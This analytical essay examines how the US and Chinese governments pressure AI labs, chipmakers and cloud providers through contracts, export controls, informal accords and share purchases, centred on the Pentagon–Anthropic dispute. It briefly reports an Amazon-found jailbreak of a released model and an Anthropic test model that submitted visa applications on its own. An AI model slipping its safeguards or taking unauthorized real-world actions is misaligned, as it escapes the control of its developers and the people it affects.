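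On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, sent an AI strategy memorandum to its commanders and agency directors. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed them to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon was already demanding this of Anthropic, and the memorandum extended the demand to every supplier. It also created a board that could waive any non-statutory requirement that slowed the delivery of AI.

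Other labs soon signed agreements. In a letter asking Hegseth for the contracts' full text, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that Axios had reported a deal with xAI on February 23 and that OpenAI had published an account of its own agreement on February 28. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe plans to put xAI's model, Grok, on both classified and unclassified networks.

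On May 1 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, listed in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Nvidia designs chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds, and OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) build models. Google does all three. The cloud companies are the same four that won the 2022 contract.

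| Lab | July 2025 award | Access to classified networks | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Since 2024, with its own limits on use | Excluded from Pentagon contracts and asking for a rehearing |
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Agreements of February and May 2026 | Supplier |
| xAI | Up to $200 million | Agreements of February and May 2026 | Supplier, as part of SpaceX |
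| Google | Up to $200 million | Agreement of May 2026 | Supplier |
| Reflection | None | Agreement of May 2026 | Supplier, though it had released no model by July |

When the Pentagon announced the agreements, some of the eight companies were still settling details, and it did not say when their models would be available or what it would pay, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026). It also did not say that the companies had agreed to anything with one another. Each had an agreement with the Pentagon, which could combine their products as it liked.

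Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the effort, said the Pentagon wanted "diversity of supply" because relying on any one partner was irresponsible. Buying from several suppliers is ordinary good practice, but it also weakens any single company's refusal, as substitutes did in the earlier calculation. If each of the four labs that won awards in 2025 refused a demand 20% of the time, independently of the others, all four would refuse about once in 600 cases.

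### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed many uses that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted Anthropic its clearance while these limits were in force, and the district court found no sign that officials had considered the company a supply-chain risk before March 2026.

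The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, then exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from December to early March.

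Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company objected that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Warren's letter shows why the word "lawful" might offer little protection. The Pentagon buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it can rewrite that directive. An "any lawful use" clause therefore leaves some of the most important decisions to the Pentagon.

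The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good argument for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for punishing Anthropic, especially since Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a different model.

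### The ultimatum and the designations

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. The Army had used a similar argument on ITT in 1945. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential.

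Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he forbade military contractors to do business with it.

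The formal designations followed in the first week of March under two statutes. One (10 U.S.C. 3252) lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems to prevent sabotage by an adversary. The other (41 U.S.C. 4713) comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing and covers a wider range of information technology. In a four-page memorandum giving the Pentagon's reasons, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

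Michael's own emails also fit poorly with that warning. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed one of the designations, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This suggests the designation was at least partly a bargaining tool, although an official might negotiate with a supplier he distrusted if he thought better terms would reduce the risk.

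Civilian agencies obeyed Trump almost at once. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, removed Claude from its AI platform on the evening of the announcement. The Treasury, the State Department and several others canceled or suspended access within days.

Anthropic sued over both designations. Lin struck down one in August, along with Trump's government-wide ban, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So in late 2026 the company was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could sell to civilian agencies.

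### Who took over the work

The Pentagon very quickly made deals to replace Anthropic. It had one with xAI before the deadline and one with OpenAI within about a day of it, and it announced the eight agreements nine weeks later. By then, OpenAI and SpaceX had deployed their models in the department, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

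Replacing the software took longer. Claude was part of Maven, a set of Palantir tools used on classified networks. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and allowed exemptions only in rare cases where no alternative existed. Contractors had to confirm in writing that they had complied.

In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations described the difficulties of replacing Claude. Contractors had used Claude to write and test their own software, and often could not tell which code it had helped to produce. Some found no good substitute for certain tasks, and some expected replacing Claude to take at least six months. The associations supported Anthropic and had reason to emphasize the difficulty, but the Pentagon's deadline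 implies that it also expected the change to take months.

The government still wanted some of Anthropic's products. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos that spring. Officials could find other models for everyday work, but apparently not one as good at hacking.

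### The ban on doing business with Anthropic

On February 27, Hegseth went beyond refusing to buy Claude and wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all had Pentagon cloud contracts, and also Nvidia if it counted as a supplier or partner. Anthropic depends on these companies for chips and data centers, and could not have continued for long if they had obeyed.

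Officials can try to stop a lab that rents its computing by threatening its suppliers, because most of the large ones also sell to the government. This is the most important part of the dispute for a separation law. An integrated company might not be safer, though. If Google's lab had refused the Pentagon's terms, Google's cloud contracts would have been at risk too, and Google's executives might have overruled the lab.

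The government eventually conceded that the ban had no legal basis. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, by the law firm Venable, compares the ban with a 2018 law against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. That law stopped federal contractors from using certain Chinese equipment even in their private business, but Congress had expressly authorized that restriction. Hegseth's ban was also broader, because it covered what contractors sold to Anthropic as well as what they bought from it. The comparison suggests that Congress could give a future defense secretary a similar power over an American company, subject to the Constitution.

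Hegseth never withdrew the ban, and in March the government's lawyer would not agree to a court order against it. The ban stood for 27 days, until Lin blocked it on March 26. No major chip or cloud supplier is known to have cut Anthropic off in that time, and Google and SpaceX agreed later in 2026 to supply Anthropic with more computing power. The Pentagon still included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX in its May agreements.

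This is good evidence that the Pentagon did not enforce the ban against suppliers, but weak evidence that it could not have. A court order prevented it from trying for most of the period, and the suppliers had strong commercial reasons to hold out. The Pentagon's main cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion to four companies, while the chip contracts in Anthropic's later stock-market filing came to about $800 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic, so a separation law that ended such investments would have removed one of their reasons to stand by Anthropic.

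Smaller companies were more easily frightened. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. The trade associations said it was unclear whether a cloud platform offering dozens of models could still sell Claude to customers with no government ties.

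The surviving designation is narrower and bars contractors from using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk explained in April. But after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may do this because it is simpler than proving that Claude played no part in a military contract. The Pentagon can thus influence companies' private business without an order that covers it. Lin noted that it could also do so by quietly not giving contracts to companies that ignore the ban.

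### Two readings of the dispute

On the more hopeful reading, one company's refusal drew public attention to an important demand, the "any lawful use" rule, which might otherwise have remained a technical matter for contract lawyers. The public learned what the Pentagon wanted and what it threatened to do, and the government had to produce its internal memorandum in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon and Google soon would. The telegraph companies of 1945, by contrast, kept their secret for 30 years. If a single company had owned every leading lab, it might have accepted the terms without anyone outside finding out.

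On the other reading, the government lost little. It had willing suppliers within days, kept the right to use Claude for six months, and excluded the company that had refused. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The punishment may also discourage future refusals. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling puts American companies at risk if they refuse Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

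Both readings are partly right. The refusal informed the public and the courts fairly well, but it did much less to prevent the government from obtaining models without Anthropic's limits. The second result probably matters more to someone who worries about domestic surveillance. The episode also doesn't show that separate ownership caused the refusal, since Anthropic's founders cared unusually strongly about these limits, and OpenAI signed even though it also rented its computing. The only support for that explanation is that Google, the most integrated of the four labs' owners, accepted the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic, which owns very little hardware, did not.

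The text of the eight agreements would be the best evidence for choosing between the two readings. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether any had received narrower language that the Pentagon did not offer Anthropic. If the agreements contain real limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the dispute may have led to protections that Anthropic could not get for itself, but if they allow any lawful use, the Pentagon got from Anthropic's competitors what it had asked for.

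The Pentagon's records could also show when other models took over Claude's classified work, how well they did it, and how many exemptions the chief information officer granted. A long delay or many exemptions would mean that a single lab's refusal disrupts the Pentagon more than the quick signing of new contracts suggests. It would be even more important to know whether the Pentagon has since used a replacement for either of the two purposes that Anthropic ruled out. If it has, the refusal did not prevent that use. Otherwise, public attention may have deterred officials, or they may never have planned to use AI in that way.

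The most useful evidence about structural separation would be any private messages between the Pentagon and Anthropic's suppliers in the 27 days before the court blocked the ban. If officials asked Amazon or Google to cut Anthropic off and the companies refused, having separately run suppliers helped protect the lab. If officials never asked, nobody yet knows what the suppliers would have done.

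## Directives, accords and informal pressure in the United States and China

Officials often get AI companies to do things just by asking. A company that receives a request has no order to challenge in court, and officials can make the same request of a chip designer, a cloud company and a lab, whoever owns them. If requests are usually enough, limits on the government's formal powers would protect separated companies less than they seem to.

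In 2026 the US government tried several methods, from an open invitation to a binding directive:

| Measure | Legal authority claimed | Who went along | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of June 2 and the review framework that followed in August | The president's general powers, with no compulsion | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Nobody known |
| Controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Export-control law | Anthropic, once it had a formal order | Anthropic, when officials first asked |
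| Limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June | No formal order known | OpenAI, with objections | Nobody known |
| White House accord, September 29 | None | Six companies | Microsoft and Amazon |
| Demand to report rogue AI behavior, October | None announced | Not yet clear | Nobody known |

### The voluntary review of new models

According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, the former AI czar, had raised concerns. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. He signed a milder version on June 2 without a ceremony.

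The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told officials to design a framework under which a lab can ask whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this using classified tests of hacking ability. The lab can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other outside partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Another clause says that the order creates no rights against the government, so a lab that takes part could not use the order itself to enforce the 30-day limit.

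Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order voluntary in form but says it sets up a significant institutional structure. Much of that structure is secret. On August 4, officials presented the finished framework to the leading companies at the White House, and those present agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and leaves key terms such as "national-security risk" undefined. Submitted models are to be kept in high-security environments, and a lab's own employees would have limited access to them during the review.

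If that last detail is accurate, labs have agreed to let the government restrict their use of their own products, although no law requires them to. They may have good commercial reasons. Smaller labs and developers of open models told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" systems. A lab that stayed out might also lose its say over who gets early access. Nobody outside the process can check whether any lab has declined a review.

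### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the date several times without hearing an objection. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. The next day, according to the same account, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

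Anthropic at first refused, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. At about 5:20 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By 10 p.m., Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone.

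The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and some of its own employees are foreign, so the directive led to Americans losing access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

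Charlie Bullock, who had also analyzed the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Congress did not design these powers for a publicly available system that customers use over the internet, and courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech. But Anthropic complied the same evening, so these doubts did not affect whether the models stayed online. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

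Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds that in the company's tests much weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, but it also reports that evaluators from the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

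Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, and they had other complaints. Herrera and Nolan note that the Washington Post reported the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before the release. Anthropic had also added about 50 organizations to a list of trusted Mythos users that the administration had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Jassy's call may have prompted the controls without being the main reason for them.

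Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes this as an exchange for security commitments. Anthropic promised the government:

- expanded access to important new models and their safeguards before release
- Anthropic staff to work alongside government evaluators
- its reports on misuse before it publishes them
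- "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research

The promise of computing power stands out because export-control law lets officials block a sale but not requisition a lab's machines. A temporary ban seems to have helped the government obtain a commitment it had no clear power to order. It is unclear how much the ban helped, because Anthropic says the commitments combine earlier work with new proposals.

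*Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that by the end of June the White House was also seeking limits on OpenAI's latest models, and that criticism of both restrictions was mounting. OpenAI objected but accepted the limits without officials needing to send a letter. It probably knew by then what had happened to a lab that refused. If so, OpenAI complied partly because of the order against its competitor, and one use of a doubtful legal power led two companies to comply.

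### Amazon as a source of information

Amazon had strong financial reasons to stay quiet. It had invested roughly $13 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to the Miami Herald. Accounts differ on how it came to speak up. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company had promptly notified Anthropic. They also said that Jassy mentioned the flaw on a call with the White House about something else, and that officials then encouraged him to tell Bessent. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story in Arab News.

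The Cairo Review's essay concludes from the episode that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. The evidence for this is mixed. Amazon's researchers apparently found the flaw by testing a product already on sale, which any capable customer could have done. Running the data centers where Claude operates does not seem to have helped them. But Amazon differed from other customers in its access to officials. Its spokesperson said governments often seek its advice on security risks because it is one of the world's largest cloud providers.

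Even so, the case shows that the argument for dispersal is incomplete. The earlier calculation treated each additional company only as another chance that someone would refuse the government, but here a separately run company gave the government grounds to act against another. If one company had owned both the cloud and the lab, its researchers would have reported to a chief executive with good reason to fix the problem privately. Separation probably gives officials more informants, which is valuable when a model is dangerous but also helps them find a pretext against a lab they dislike.

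### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 came largely from the industry. According to reports summarized in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, got the idea while talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support among the other guests, and administration officials helped shape the text. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The one-page accord has no penalties or timeline. The companies promise internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

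Six companies signed the accord, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They appear to be Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the six that Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists at the meeting. If so, the accord includes Nvidia, the leading chip designer, but only one of the three largest cloud companies, Google. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

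Microsoft and Amazon are not known to have suffered for staying out of the accord. This is weak evidence that companies can safely ignore informal pressure, because large companies already do most of what the accord covers and the government lost almost nothing by their absence. For separation, the accord's more important effect may be that it gave companies from all three layers a common text and a habit of meeting the president together. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation.

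### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair. Its other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist whom he put in charge of the federal personnel office the same year.

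In its first demand, made before it had adopted a charter, the Force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and correct it immediately. An Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications prompted the demand, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The leaders warned that late notice or inadequate correction "will not be tolerated", but announced no rule or penalty.

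The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. This started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology, which ends on February 12, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The members discussed no new laws or rules. They asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. Clayton will help run a working group on the September accord, which Trump has called "morally binding", and Michael will build the system through which labs report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

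A company that receives a request from this group has to consider what else its members control. Michael's department can exclude a supplier from military contracts, as Anthropic had learned. A lab might therefore report an incident mainly because of what else the members could do to it. Still, a working system for reporting incidents would be useful under almost any view of AI policy, and companies might well have agreed to one without pressure.

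### Rivals that went to the government first

Companies also cooperate without being asked. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and did not disclose the algorithms or their methods. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to newer standards faster. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the Americans and confirmed that it was valid.

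No known order required this. Security researchers normally tell whoever can fix a flaw before they tell the public, and few people would want the two labs to have done otherwise. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so the same briefing could help it read other people's messages until everyone has switched. The labs are fierce competitors, and Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration, still shut out of Pentagon contracts and asking a court to reconsider. Both nevertheless worked with the state because they thought it was right. Separate ownership and limits on emergency powers would not prevent this kind of cooperation, and a government with worse intentions could try to present its own project in similar terms.

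### How China steers its companies

China's government has more ways to direct private companies and, perhaps for that reason, less need to take them over. The Cairo Review's essay calls this "state steering". The government's tools affect each layer differently.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can therefore delay a chatbot's public release without owning any part of the company that built it. This requirement is close to the preclearance that Trump's June order expressly does not authorize.

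**Chips.** Chinese officials influence which chips companies buy, often without publishing anything. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. That November, Reuters reported guidance that new data centers with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Data centers less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Such guidance ties a cloud company to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei about as firmly as common ownership would, at least for new purchases.

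According to the essay, the state agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies is pressing them to build more computing capacity. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, refers to government purchases of computing services, computing leases, and national "monitoring and dispatch". Dispatch here means assigning work to data centers centrally, much as an electricity grid operator assigns generation to power stations. A government that did this on a large scale could let a favored lab use machines belonging to several owners.

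**Party channels.** China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organizations to operate inside them. Leaders also deal with executives in person. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Jack Ma of Alibaba and Liang Wenfeng of the lab DeepSeek. The guests represented all three layers, as did those at the White House lunch 19 months later.

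China's official policy still supports private ownership, and the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirms that private companies are an important part of the economy. The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas American agencies use several labs' models and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. So although China's government has the stronger tools, it has not obviously used them to join its labs to its armed forces. Such work would be hard to see from outside, however.

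### Whether a takeover would damage the labs

The essay argues that Beijing holds back because a seized lab could lose its best people and fall behind. A leading lab also needs contact with researchers elsewhere, commercial customers and the freedom to change its products quickly. Chinese policy documents stress pay reform, recruitment and movement between companies and research institutes, which suggests that officials know this. The essay predicts that they would consider harder measures in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable lab resisting guidance. Even then, they would probably begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access and control over computing power.

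This is plausible, but most of the evidence is indirect because no government has yet seized a frontier lab. The nearest test was an attempt by Chinese officials to influence DeepSeek's choice of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged the company to use Huawei's processors after the success of its R1 model. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on them, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. Officials persuaded DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips, but evidently let it return to Nvidia when they proved inadequate for training.

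That example also suggests that heavy steering can harm a lab without a change of ownership. And the argument applies only if the government cares about the labs' continued progress. A government that wanted a surveillance tool, and already had a copy of a good model, might accept a lab falling behind.

### What would show that informal pressure has limits

Anthropic's refusal of a request from officials on the afternoon of June 12 is the best American evidence so far that informal pressure has limits. The officials then had to find a statute. That took only a few hours, but it produced a written order with a stated legal basis, which members of Congress could question and others could challenge.

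A clearer test of whether the review is voluntary would come if a lab released a covered model without offering the 30 days of access. The review would be voluntary in practice, as it is under the June order, if officials did nothing in response, but not if they imposed export controls or the lab soon lost a contract or a license on some other ground. Outsiders could tell that such a test had occurred only if the government published the framework and a list of the models it had reviewed.

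It is also unclear how much informal requests depend on the legal powers behind them. Suppose a court held that export controls do not cover access to a model that stays on its developer's machines. If labs then began to refuse requests they had previously accepted, the threat of an order had been their main reason for agreeing, and narrower statutes would give companies real protection. If they kept agreeing, their main reason would be patriotism, fear of losing contracts or a wish to shape the rules. The Force's proposals in February 2027 may offer another clue, because officials who found requests sufficient would have little reason to ask Congress for new powers.

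In China, the question is whether companies follow guidance that costs them money. Purchase records would show whether they kept buying foreign chips through intermediaries after officials discouraged it, or moved their training to data centers abroad. The essay lists offshore computing among the things that might push Beijing toward harsher measures, which suggests that companies can sometimes evade its control. Foreign customers can similarly limit Washington. If officials can withdraw an American model overnight, some governments and businesses may prefer Chinese models whose weights they can download and keep.

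## Government shares and outright takeover

A government can also acquire some of a company's shares or take over the whole company. The US government has bought shares in one large chipmaker, and officials have discussed stakes in the leading labs, but it has not taken over an AI company. Whether a takeover would be worth the trouble depends on whether a seized lab could still build leading models.

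### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in Intel, the American chip manufacturer, at $20.47 each. The total was $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, according to Intel's announcement. The government used no new money, paying instead with $5.7 billion of manufacturing grants it had not yet paid out and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. The share price was below the market price, and Price and Liedtke (2025) reported the government's paper profit within a day in *Trump’s Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain*.

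The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, but gave it little control. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. Officials had more influence before the government owned any shares. About two weeks before the deal, Donald Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Tan kept his job and then negotiated the sale.

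One of the terms discourages Intel, which both designs and makes chips, from separating the two businesses. The government received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its own chip factories falls below 51%. If Intel sold most of the factories, the government could buy cheap stock at the other shareholders' expense.

Other deals show that the size of a government's stake is a poor guide to its influence over a company. US Steel gave the White House a "golden share" to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this lets the government veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions. In the financial crisis that began in 2008, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold, according to Value the Markets' *Trump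 says Intel agreed to give US a stake in its company*. It forced out the company's chief executive in March 2009, before it owned the shares, as a condition of further loans. A separation law that only limited ownership percentages would not stop the government from gaining influence through golden shares or loan conditions.

### What became of the proposed stakes in labs

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part, and the Washington Examiner reported that the announcement surprised some of the companies. The next week Trump promised to meet 12 or 15 executives about "giving back something to the public".

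OpenAI made the most specific offer. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the valuation of its March funding round. Other leading labs would give the same percentage to a single government fund, modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary.

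On June 18, Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of the bill for a 50% public stake. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. As of early December 2026, none of these proposals was known to have given the government shares in a frontier lab.

People disagree about what a 5% stake would do. SiliconANGLE says it might let the White House regulate the labs' research and sales more actively. Axios points out that it would give the government a financial interest in decisions about limiting a model's release. That interest would be fairly small. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, which is unlikely to decide a question of national security. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of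 Socialism* (2026), sees the offer as a payment to avoid attacks from Trump. If he is right, the stake would reflect the government's existing power over OpenAI more than it would add to it.

### Could the state become the common owner?

A government that held shares in a chipmaker, a cloud company and a lab would own parts of all three layers, which a separation law would forbid a private company to do. The law might not apply to the government, because courts presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government. A ban on any "person" owning two layers would therefore bind Microsoft but probably not the Treasury, unless Congress expressly included the government.

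Small stakes would still fall well short of common ownership. A parent company can replace the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary, but the government cannot do that at Intel and could not do it with 5% of OpenAI. Each company's directors also have duties to its other shareholders, who could sue if a lab accepted a bad contract to help a chipmaker in which the government had invested.

The Sanders bill would go much further. It would give a fund half the stock, with voting rights, of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, and the fund could never sell it. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Sanders wants the board to be able to block harmful developments, but it could also press every large lab to adopt the same policy.

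The bill requires "structural separation" between a company's AI business and the rest, so that the tax falls only on AI. Google would presumably have to detach its lab from other parts of the company, and the fund would own half of that lab and half of each of its rivals. This could separate the layers while putting the labs under a common owner.

Private shareholdings already connect the layers. Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI when the lab restructured (Nolan, 2025). When Anthropic went public in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of TSMC bought about $26 billion of its stock at the offering price (Anthropic, 2026). These purchases amounted to only about 2% of the company, though some of the buyers already held shares. A government that took over Microsoft today would also get more than a quarter of OpenAI. If a separation law had ended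 that investment, the government would have to acquire OpenAI's shares separately.

### The railroads and telephones in the First World War

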